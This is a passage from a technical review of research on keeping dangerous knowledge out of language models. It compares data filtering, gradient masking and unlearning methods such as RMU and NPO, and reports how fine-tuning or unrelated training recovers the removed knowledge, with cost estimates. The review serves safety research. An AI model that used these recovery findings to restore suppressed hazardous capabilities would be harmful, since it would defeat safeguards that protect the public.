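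After post-training, a model pretrained on toxic text can become less toxic than one pretrained on clean text. In theory, KL-regularised training with a fixed reward should leave the model that saw more toxic text with higher odds of toxic output. Yet before DPO the model with toxic data was much more toxic than the clean one, and afterwards it was much less toxic. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar reversal with text about misaligned AI. The theory treats each answer separately, but training a real network on one answer also affects others. If a model represents toxicity clearly, training against a few toxic answers may therefore reduce many others. These results make it doubtful that filtering offensive text always improves the finished model, although both reversals come from small models and few training runs.

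Li and colleagues never trained their corrected models any further, so their results don't show whether the corrections would survive more training. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can turn it off and get a model that is more toxic than the clean one. DPO does change the weights, but its effect on GPT-2 was easy to undo by intervening inside the network. Maini and colleagues did test robustness, but they measured compliance with harmful requests, not toxic language. A model may refuse to help with fraud and still continue an insulting sentence, so robustness on one measure doesn't predict robustness on the other.

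To compare the approaches directly, researchers could pretrain models on unfiltered, filtered, rewritten and deliberately toxic corpora, apply the same DPO to each, then fine-tune them on harmless and harmful data and measure their toxicity after each. If the model with extra toxic text stayed less toxic than the filtered one throughout, there would be little reason to filter offensive language. If it became more toxic again, its advantage would only help developers who keep the weights private and control any further training.

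## Models pretrained without a field of knowledge

Toxic language is so common in ordinary text that Longpre and colleagues' models could still produce plenty of it even after strict filtering. Specialist knowledge should be easier to remove, because most of it is in a small share of documents with a recognisable vocabulary. A model pretrained without those documents comes close to the never-exposed model that the relearning test requires.

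For that test, researchers take the filtered model and one treated after pretraining, for instance by unlearning, and fine-tune both on the same texts about the subject. They measure how much training each needs to match an untreated model. If the treated model needs far less than the filtered one, it had kept something that the filtered model lacks.

Filtering errors bias the comparison in opposite directions. Filters miss some documents on the subject, so the filtered model starts with a little knowledge and the gap looks smaller than it should. They also remove harmless text from neighbouring fields. A model that knows less general biology, for example, will probably be slower to learn any specialized branch of it, which makes the gap look larger.

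### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights to test whether filtering the training data could keep them from learning dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and dangerous applications. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

Their filter had two stages. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, the first checked documents against a list of about 6,000 terms, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents passed this stage and stayed in the corpus without further checks. The second stage was a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, that could review the remaining documents and keep the harmless ones. It used less than 1 percent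 of the computing that went into training the model.

The strictest version dropped every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier, which removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining corpus. A milder version used the classifier as well, but only on the data for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens. All models were trained on the same number of tokens, so training the filtered ones repeated some of the remaining text slightly more often.

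O'Brien and colleagues measured the missing knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but tend to accompany more dangerous expertise. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the full set right, and the researchers trained their models only until the scores passed about 50 percent. They therefore made two harder versions. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, which had 1,076 questions, they never showed the model the options together and instead checked which answer the model gave the highest probability.

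On the second version, the filtered models scored at about chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method. This method trains small additions to the weights so that harmful text produces activations perpendicular to the original ones, while harmless text produces the same activations as before. Filtering caused no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

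### What fine-tuning brought back

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the documents used to build the term list, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier post-training safeguards. The researchers report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as the post-training methods in their comparison.

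A second experiment gives better evidence that circuit breaking leaves knowledge in the model. The researchers fine-tuned both the circuit-breaking and the filtered models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no special connection to the removed subject. The circuit-breaking models soon regained the ability to answer questions on the subject, while the filtered models' scores did not change. WikiText therefore cannot have taught the answers, so the circuit-breaking models must still have had them.

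The experiment measured how slowly the filtered models learned under a few kinds of attack, and the paper describes such tests as a lower bound on what a better attack could achieve. Co-author Stephen Casper's statement in a University of Oxford announcement is stronger than this evidence supports. He said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training.

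Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using it, and adding circuit breaking to a filtered model combined the two kinds of protection. But fine-tuning a model and then giving it the abstract defeated every defence they tried. (Someone who can already find the right abstract may not gain much from the model.)

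O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the filtered models false biology by adding documents that Claude had rewritten to contain errors. They expected this to make the real facts harder to learn, but it often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better, so even the harder tests may partly measure something other than knowledge.

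These results seem to conflict with *Safety Pretraining*, in which filtering alone did not make models refuse more reliably. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of those models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They speculate that the results differ because the filters removed different kinds of content. A precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, and a model that has never seen it cannot easily work it out. Insulting someone or agreeing to help with a crime takes no precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do either from text that no filter would catch. This explanation fits the evidence on toxicity.

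### A smaller effect at Anthropic

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) reports a similar experiment at Anthropic. The researchers used a small classifier to remove documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained a model of "medium" size from scratch. Accuracy on questions from WMDP, the wider set that includes WMDP-Bio, fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Random guessing scores 25 percent, so filtering removed a third of the accuracy above chance. The researchers found no significant drop on general knowledge, natural science, code or prose.

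The unfiltered model had little knowledge to begin with, which limits what the experiment can show. The figures also come from one of several filter settings that the researchers compared on these same tests, so they may slightly overstate how well the method works. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been the most accurate at recognising harmful documents in a machine-written test set, but adding it as a second check made the filter worse, slightly raising the model's score on the harmful questions. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the machine-written documents. They left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

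Several companies say they filter their pretraining data for harmful content. In documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI says it filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of these developers says precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't use the released models as comparison models that never saw the harmful content.

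### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing a subject by dropping whole documents is imprecise. If an article about farming contains one sentence on a disease, a document filter must either keep that sentence or discard the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related field.

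Rathi and Radford needed a label for every token. They picked out 600 features related to medicine from a sparse autoencoder for another model, Gemma 2. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. The label could also spread to neighbouring tokens, so that it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". They used these labels to train a classifier that needed much less compute, and ran it over the whole corpus.

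They then tried two ways of filtering tokens. Loss masking lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a blank marker, so the model never reads them. In models with 521 million weights, token filtering hurt performance on biology less than document filtering did when both hurt performance on medicine equally.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The slowdown is the ratio $C_f/C^*$, where $C_f$ is the compute used to train a filtered model and $C^*$ is the smaller amount of compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal.

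The second figure is probably less exact than it sounds. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. The largest model (1,800 million weights) would then have used about $(1{,}800/61)^2 \approx 870$ times as much compute as the smallest (61 million). A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model trained with far less compute than the smallest one, so the figure apparently depends on extrapolating the trend.

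Tests that depend less directly on the training loss also showed a large effect. The 1.8-billion-weight models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores outside biology and medicine did not noticeably fall. After chat training, the token-filtered models correctly answered consumers' health questions at least ten times less often than the unfiltered model, and one of them wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

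Rathi and Radford tested relearning by fine-tuning the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. One model had gone through RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on unwanted text towards a random direction. At the largest model size, matching that loss took 1.5 times as much fine-tuning after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as much after loss masking, and 13 times as much after token removal. The RMU model started with a higher medical loss than any of the filtered models, but its loss dropped steeply almost at once, which suggests it had kept much of its medical knowledge. The evidence would have been much weaker with only the document-filtered model for comparison, probably because that model had learned some medicine from sentences in other documents.

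Token filtering became much less effective with even a small increase in labeling errors, which the researchers tested by flipping labels at random. They could partly make up for a poor classifier by removing many more tokens and training larger models, though this somewhat reduced the models' general ability.

### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

Filtering has made it harder for models to recognise toxic text, so it might also make refusal training less reliable. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their chat models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary requests. On new health questions, the model with token removal refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model generalised badly, refusing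 ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford think that refusal is easy for the token-filtered model because it only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is different, since a toxic sentence can consist entirely of familiar words. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, probes on the filtered models separated medical from other text almost as well as probes on the unfiltered one, but were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but not to refuse one branch of medicine and discuss another. The explanation doesn't account for the document-filtered model's poor results, though, since medicine should have been fairly unfamiliar to it too.

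### Steering knowledge into removable weights

Filtering works badly when labels are wrong, and it also removes knowledge that has legitimate uses. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead kept the unwanted text in the corpus and controlled which weights could learn from it. Their method, selective gradient masking, improves on the earlier gradient routing method.

Before training, they reserve a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. Call the reserved weights $\theta_F$ and all the others $\theta_R$. What happens in a training step depends on the label of the text:

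| Label | While predicting | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | The model uses all its weights | Only $\theta_F$ |
| Clearly something else | $\theta_F$ is set to zero | Only $\theta_R$ |
| Uncertain | The model uses all its weights | Both |

For unwanted text, the program computes the whole gradient but sets the part for $\theta_R$ to zero before updating the parameters. Training on text about other subjects makes $\theta_R$ work without $\theta_F$. After training, the developer permanently sets $\theta_F$ to zero. A copy of the model saved before this deletion retains knowledge of the unwanted subject and could be given to trusted users.

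The method tolerates missing labels because, once $\theta_F$ has begun to specialise in the subject, unwanted text in the uncertain group mostly changes $\theta_F$, even though nothing stops it from changing $\theta_R$. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After $\theta_F$ was deleted, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent as many. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. If the data had been filtered instead, the model would have learned Spanish from all the unlabelled text in the normal way.

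In a more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues used selective masking to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The labels covered whole articles, so some biology remained in articles on other subjects. They compared selective masking with a weak filter that dropped only biology articles and a strict one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general ability, selective masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. Selective masking also made training on general knowledge about 5 or 6 percent less efficient.

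They then fine-tuned each model until it matched an unfiltered model's loss on biology:

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, then RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The RMU model relearned biology about seven times as fast as the filtered models, so it had kept some of that knowledge. Selective masking did as well as the strict filter, although part of its resistance to relearning may come from the model being slightly worse overall. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the masked model lost its advantage over a weakly filtered model whose training had been stopped early to give the two similar general ability.

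This result also shows that exposure alone does not make content permanent. The model trained with selective masking had seen the biology articles, yet after deletion it relearned biology about as slowly as a model that had not. Ordinary training seems to make content hard to remove because it spreads each document's effect across weights that the model also needs for other subjects. But these models are very small, and the researchers measured only their loss on text, not whether they could answer questions.

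### Making a subject harder to learn

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression in *DETER*. They ranked web documents by medical content and excluded the highest-ranking ones, which held 20 percent of the tokens, from ordinary pretraining. They used the most medical of these documents, which held a quarter of the removed tokens, as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one gradient ascent step on these examples at five times the current learning rate (three times for the largest model). Gradient ascent often damages a finished model's general abilities, but during pretraining the ordinary steps in between can repair some of the damage.

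The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it matched the unfiltered model's loss on such papers:

| Millions of tokens | 113M weights | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filter | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filter, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filter with DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

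At the largest size, DETER required 20 times as much fine-tuning as the document filter alone, and its general loss was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. Here Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to an already filtered model, so this row does not show how much knowledge RMU leaves in an unfiltered one.

The DETER model relearned far more slowly than a model pretrained on filtered data, so it passes the one-sided test of erasure. It would fail Yoon and colleagues' two-sided test, because suppression has pushed it further from the content than a model that was never exposed to it. Slower relearning may be an advantage for a developer who wants to release a model's weights.

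One of the paper's side experiments shows that a model's loss before fine-tuning can greatly overstate how much knowledge has been removed. The optimiser, the part of the training program that applies the gradients, usually keeps running averages of past gradients. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for ordinary training and suppression. When they used shared averages in their smallest model, medical loss increased by 10.99 instead of 0.47. But nearly all of the extra loss disappeared in the first few fine-tuning steps, and the total amount of fine-tuning needed hardly changed.

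Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of what the largest model had seen in pretraining, whereas Shilov and colleagues' much smaller filtered models needed at least 85 million. The choice of measure may explain part of this gap. Loss on medical papers depends partly on how scientists write, which a model trained on web pages can learn quickly, and the unfiltered model it has to match has had no such training. In the Wikipedia experiment, the fine-tuning articles had the same style as the pretraining data, so learning the style helped less. On medical questions, the DETER model remained worse than the filtered one even after a longer fine-tuning run, though the token-filtered model had by then become just as bad.

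### Filtering viral proteins

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models that read proteins instead of text. The team included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, which also took part in Deep Ignorance. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters, and researchers use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein.

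Researchers pretrained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. The broadest filter also removed similar proteins from other organisms. Filtering mainly weakened predictions for viral proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models. From the smallest to the largest model, the rank correlation between predicted mutation effects in viral proteins and laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, the two increases were almost identical (0.232 and 0.231). Much of the lost performance came from a single family of viruses, on which the unfiltered models had been especially good.

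Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. The most expensive case, training the 3-billion-weight model to fill in hidden letters, took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor and cost 47 to 79 US dollars at the researchers' prices. The recovery also extended beyond a narrow test. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the recovered and unfiltered models further on laboratory data, the two reached nearly the same accuracy on viral and non-viral proteins.

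The filtered models had to learn the removed knowledge, and they did so cheaply. This result counts against filtering as a safeguard, but it does not show that the models had kept the knowledge. Without a filtered model for comparison, a researcher who saw a treated protein model recover for 80 dollars might wrongly conclude that the treatment had left the knowledge in place.

Scale AI also reports that researchers could recover harmful knowledge from Evo 2, an open DNA model trained on filtered data, and suggests that some of this knowledge had persisted in the model's hidden layers. The second claim is harder to establish because nobody knows how well the model would have done without the filter, as Maiwald and colleagues point out about another study of Evo 2.

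### Why text and protein models might differ

Fine-tuning the text models may cost about as much as fine-tuning the protein models. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full fine-tuning run in Deep Ignorance, which took ten thousand steps, cost about 50 dollars, provided that the attacker already had suitable data and the skill to use it. That is a similar amount of computing to the 80 dollars' worth used on the protein models. The protein models also had more opportunity to recover the missing knowledge, since their fine-tuning could run to about 1.3 billion tokens, while the text models' fine-tuning stopped at 305 million.

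The fine-tuning data probably mattered as well. Fine-tuning gave the protein models the same sequences that the filter had removed, which are nearly all public and catalogued. The biology filter for text removed about 8 percent of more than 400 million documents, while the fine-tuning set had 24,453 documents. Much of what the filter removed was harmless, but some of it may have provided background that the fine-tuning set lacked.

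The tests also differ in how closely they match the training. Fine-tuning trains a protein model to fill in hidden letters, and researchers read its predictions about mutations from the same probabilities. A text model trained on scientific papers learns to continue papers, but is then tested on questions about them. It may get much better at continuing papers before it gets better at answering questions. This could also be why Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models recovered so quickly, since they only had to match a loss on papers.

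Another possibility is that proteins have more in common with one another than scientific facts do. All proteins follow the same chemistry, so a model that has learned from millions of non-viral proteins may need only a little more data to handle viral ones. But when the filter removed only some families of viruses, models with 650 million weights got worse mainly at those families, even though they had trained on others. The models evidently learned little about one viral family from the proteins of another, which counts against this explanation.

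The findings also differ on how model size affects the amount of fine-tuning needed to undo a filter. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered text models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more. This may be because the larger text models were pretrained on more data, while the protein models were all pretrained on the same amount. No model in these studies whose size is public has more than 6.9 billion weights, so it is still unknown how much fine-tuning would undo a filter in a much larger model.

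## Tests of whether unlearning removes knowledge

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it cannot help a developer whose model already exists. Unlearning tries to remove unwanted knowledge from a trained model. The filtering experiments suggested that one unlearning method, RMU, leaves some of that knowledge in place. Other tests cover more methods without a second pretraining run, and recent work partly explains why the knowledge comes back.

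### What unlearning methods change

Most methods train on the retain set to protect the model's other abilities, and they differ mainly in how they treat the forget set.

Gradient ascent raises the ordinary next-token loss on the forget set. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set, which gives "gradient difference". This method minimises

$$-L_{\mathrm{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta),$$

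where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain set. It directly lowers the probability of the tokens in the forget texts. The forget loss has no upper limit, and the push on a token does not weaken as the token becomes unlikely, so a long run can ruin the model.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is DPO with only the rejected answers. In the form that Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) give in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, it minimises

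$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

over the forget texts $x$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning. NPO also lowers the probability of the forget texts, but it stops sooner. If the log-probability of a text has fallen by $d$, the push on it is $2/(1+e^{\beta d})$ times that of gradient ascent. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a passage of 100 tokens, each of which has become about 40 percent less likely. Then $d$ is about 50, and the push has dropped to 1.3 percent of its starting strength. This protects the model from damage, but it also means that training nearly stops while the passage is still fairly easy for the model to predict.

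RMU works on activations instead of probabilities. For every token $t$ in the forget texts, it pushes the activation $h(t)$ at a chosen layer towards a fixed random vector $u$, scaled by a constant $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{t \in x} \|h(t) - c\,u\|^2\Big].$$

A second term keeps activations on the retain set at their original values. Later layers then receive noise whenever the text involves the forbidden subject. A related method, MLP Breaking, pushes the output of the feed-forward layers to be perpendicular to their original output, much as circuit breaking does.

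None of these objectives directly penalizes knowledge that remains in the weights. Gradient difference and NPO can succeed by changing only the last steps of computation before the output, and RMU can succeed by disrupting how the model retrieves the knowledge.

### Splitting the facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, started from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If $\theta$ stands for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, removal requires

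$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the weights after unlearning should look no different from how they would have looked had the answer been 1949.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger designed a test for it. They collected facts where knowing some does not help in guessing the others, and divided them at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$. They applied unlearning to both groups, fine-tuned the model on $T$ alone, and measured its accuracy on $V$.

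They used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from the general knowledge test MMLU, and questions from WMDP on biology and cybersecurity. For WMDP, they removed near-duplicates and questions that shared a template, which cut 3,260 questions to 785. Each run had 628 questions in $T$ and 157 in $V$. They rewrote the questions as plain sentences for unlearning but used four-option questions for fine-tuning and testing, so a method could not pass by suppressing only one wording of a fact.

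They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that lowered accuracy on the retain set by at most 5 percent. Gradient difference and RMU lowered accuracy on the forget set considerably, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. After fine-tuning on $T$, the unlearned models reached at least 88 percent of the accuracy on $V$ that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning, whichever method was used. Because the original model had the same fine-tuning, practice with the question format cannot explain the recovery.

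When Deeb and Roger used RMU to unlearn the dates of events, they increased its strength until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent. Fine-tuning still brought back most of the dates in $V$.

### Why the recovered facts must have been there

An ordinary relearning test needs a comparison model that was never exposed to the content, to show how much of the recovered knowledge is newly learned. In this test, the fine-tuning data contain none of the facts in $V$, so a model that answers questions about them must already have contained the answers. O'Brien and colleagues used the same reasoning when they fine-tuned circuit-breaking models on unrelated Wikipedia articles.

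The reasoning depends on $T$ containing no information about $V$. Deeb and Roger checked this with invented people who had random birth years. They took a Llama model with no previous training on this data, trained it on four fifths of the birth years and tested it on the rest. The highest score across many training settings was 31.2 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Some of the excess is probably luck, since this was the best of many results. They could not run the same check on the real facts, because every available model had learned them in pretraining. Some MMLU questions, for instance, may be answerable by general reasoning, so their independence is a matter of judgement.

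A failure to recover $V$ would be harder to interpret, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, fine-tuning on some of them might not expose the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create a difficult case of this kind. They taught a model random birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then used only the second half to unlearn some birthdays and keep others. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 percent, although the layers that held them had not changed. Fine-tuning on $T$ raised it to 83 percent. After a long search for good training settings, the test also recovered facts from a model that its developers had deliberately made hard to fine-tune.

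The method applies to fewer cases than the definition suggests. It needs many separate facts, so it cannot show whether a model has lost a skill, such as programming, or a prejudice.

### What 88 percent means

A percentage of accuracy overstates recovery on multiple-choice questions, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of them right. Suppose a model scores 65 percent before unlearning and 57 percent after unlearning and recovery. It has regained 57/65, or 88 percent, of its accuracy. Its margin above chance has gone from 40 points to 32, which is 80 percent:

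$$\frac{57-25}{65-25} = 0.8.$$

If the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, it knew about 53 percent of the answers before unlearning and 43 percent after unlearning and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore did not recover about a fifth of the facts the model had known. Unlearning may have removed them, or this particular fine-tuning may not have been enough to bring them out.

The difference matters more when little accuracy returns. In this example, a model that had lost every fact would still reach 25/65, or 38 percent, of its original accuracy, so a "recovery rate" of 38 percent would mean that unlearning had completely succeeded.

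### Facts learned in pretraining and facts added later

The result was different when Deeb and Roger taught the model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning. The model recovered most of them after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35 percent after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. Guessing would produce a similar rate if the model had known nearly all the birthdays before unlearning.

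Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, as in Jain and colleagues' wrapper experiments. A fact from pretraining may also have appeared in many documents and be connected to other facts the model learned, whereas an invented birthday has no such connections. The experiment provides no direct evidence for either explanation, and the comparison rests on a single set of invented facts and has proved fragile. In an earlier version of the experiment, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and the information came back after unlearning. The result changed when Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates.

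Yu and colleagues' experiments on training order seem to show the opposite, since the most recent dataset was usually the hardest to unlearn. But they measured how far unlearning progressed, not how much knowledge returned after further training, and the models learned all of the datasets during fine-tuning.

If the difference is real, it affects much of the literature. Many studies fine-tune a model on invented facts and then unlearn them, because it takes little compute to produce a model that was never trained on those facts. Their unlearning methods may look more thorough than they would on knowledge from pretraining.

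### Why training on some facts brings back others

To look for the cause, Xiao and colleagues recorded the feed-forward activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and computed their principal components. These are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

Unlearning mainly changed the activations along the dominant components, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90 percent of that change. Along the minor components, unlearning changed less, but fine-tuning also reversed much less of what had changed. Xiao and colleagues derive this pattern from a simplified model of training in which the network responds linearly to small changes in its weights. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$, the share of the change that $T_r$ steps of relearning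 reverse is roughly

$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T_r),$$

with $c$ a positive constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time fine-tuning has undone 99 percent of the change along the high-variance component, it has undone only 4.5 percent along the low-variance one.

This would explain the result of the fact-splitting test. Unlearning had mostly affected the dominant components, which carry what many texts on a subject have in common. Training on the facts in $T$ therefore also restores these components for the facts in $V$, and training on any similar text could cancel most of the unlearning too.

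Harmless data can bring back unlearned knowledge without sharing its subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared shared subject with shared sentence form, using TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They took a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the whole set, made it unlearn ten authors, and then tried to bring back those authors' full names with two kinds of harmless data. One consisted of other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions asking for different authors' full names, in the same words as the forgotten questions.

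After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on questions worded like the unlearned ones brought the names back within a few updates, while fine-tuning on other questions about the same authors never did. To see why, Yoon and colleagues separated the tokens of each answer into the name and the template around it ("The full name of the author is ..."). As unlearning went on, the loss rose more on the template than on the name. The model had mostly unlearned how to begin the sentence, and once fine-tuning restored the beginning, the model produced the name again.

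They then had GPT-4o rephrase the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. The template and the name now lost probability at about the same rate, and after 50 unlearning steps the names did not return. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, with an average score of 0.31 on questions about authors it was supposed to remember, compared with 0.16 after unlearning with the original wording.

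Yoon and colleagues' claim that sentence form is the main cause of relearning in general is less secure. They also re-examined an earlier benchmark in which relearning had been attributed to shared subject matter, and found that models had been trained for more steps on the more relevant datasets. With equal steps, the advantage largely disappeared. Knowledge about Harry Potter returned about as well after training on "Lorem ipsum" filler as after training on descriptions of the characters. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to similar syntax, which they measure by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. On their scale from 0 to 1, however, the filler scored only 0.18 and the character descriptions 0.19, which may be little more than any two texts would score. A simpler explanation is that almost any further training weakened the unlearning.

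Restored templates also cannot fully explain what Deeb and Roger found, since they unlearned plain sentences and fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. Template effects may be strongest for facts like those in TOFU, which the model learned in fine-tuning and has only ever seen in one form.

### Unlearning along the minor components

If relearning mostly restores the dominant components, a method that leaves them alone should last longer. Xiao and colleagues remove these components from the activation before they compute the unlearning loss:

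$$\mathcal{P}_\perp(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle h, v_k \rangle\, v_k.$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average activation and the other $v_k$ are the top principal components. The loss then acts mainly on the remaining components. They call this minor component unlearning (MCU) and combine it with CIR, an existing technique that removes dominant components from the gradient instead. The table gives accuracy on $V$ after fine-tuning on $T$, where guessing would again score 25 percent.

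| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

With both techniques, only 4 percent of the margin above chance returned on biology, 14 percent on dates and 20 percent on cybersecurity. With plain MLP Breaking, 87 percent returned on biology. The model's MMLU score, a measure of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 65.1 percent to between 63.8 and 64.7 percent. These results are far better than any Deeb and Roger obtained on facts from pretraining.

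CIR accounts for most of the improvement. On biology, MCU without CIR lowered the score only from 58.8 to 57.5 percent, and adding MCU to CIR lowered it from 29.7 to 26.4 percent. $V$ has fewer than 157 biology questions, so a gap of about 3 points corresponds to five questions or fewer. MCU contributes more on cybersecurity, and a control supports the explanation. When Xiao and colleagues removed random or middling components instead of the dominant ones, the score was about the same as with CIR alone.

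Resistance of this kind may not mean that the knowledge was erased. According to the formula, changes along minor components also wear off, but more slowly, so a longer attack might recover more. However, Xiao and colleagues also argue that the gradients along these components cancel out across examples, which would prevent recovery even in a long attack. Their main comparison does not include a model pretrained without the facts, and they leave jailbreaks for later work.

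### Audits of the activations

Fine-tuning attacks are expensive to run well, since the outcome depends on finding good settings. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, propose to measure what is left directly. Let $Y$ record whether a text belongs to the forget set, and let $B$ and $U$ be the activations that the text produces in the model before and after unlearning. The information about $Y$ in each model has two parts:

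$$I(Y;B) = I^{B}_{\mathrm{uniq}} + I_\cap, \qquad I(Y;U) = I^{U}_{\mathrm{uniq}} + I_\cap.$$

$I_\cap$ is the information that the original and unlearned models share, which Goel and colleagues call residual knowledge. $I^{B}_{\mathrm{uniq}}$ is the information that only the original model has, so it is what unlearning removed. To estimate $I_\cap$, they train a probe on each model's final hidden layer and require the two probes to make the same predictions.

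When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unlearned the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 in a model trained without those authors. Across several models, residual knowledge correlated with the success of two kinds of attack, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.71. An established test of whether a text was in the training data did worse in every comparison.

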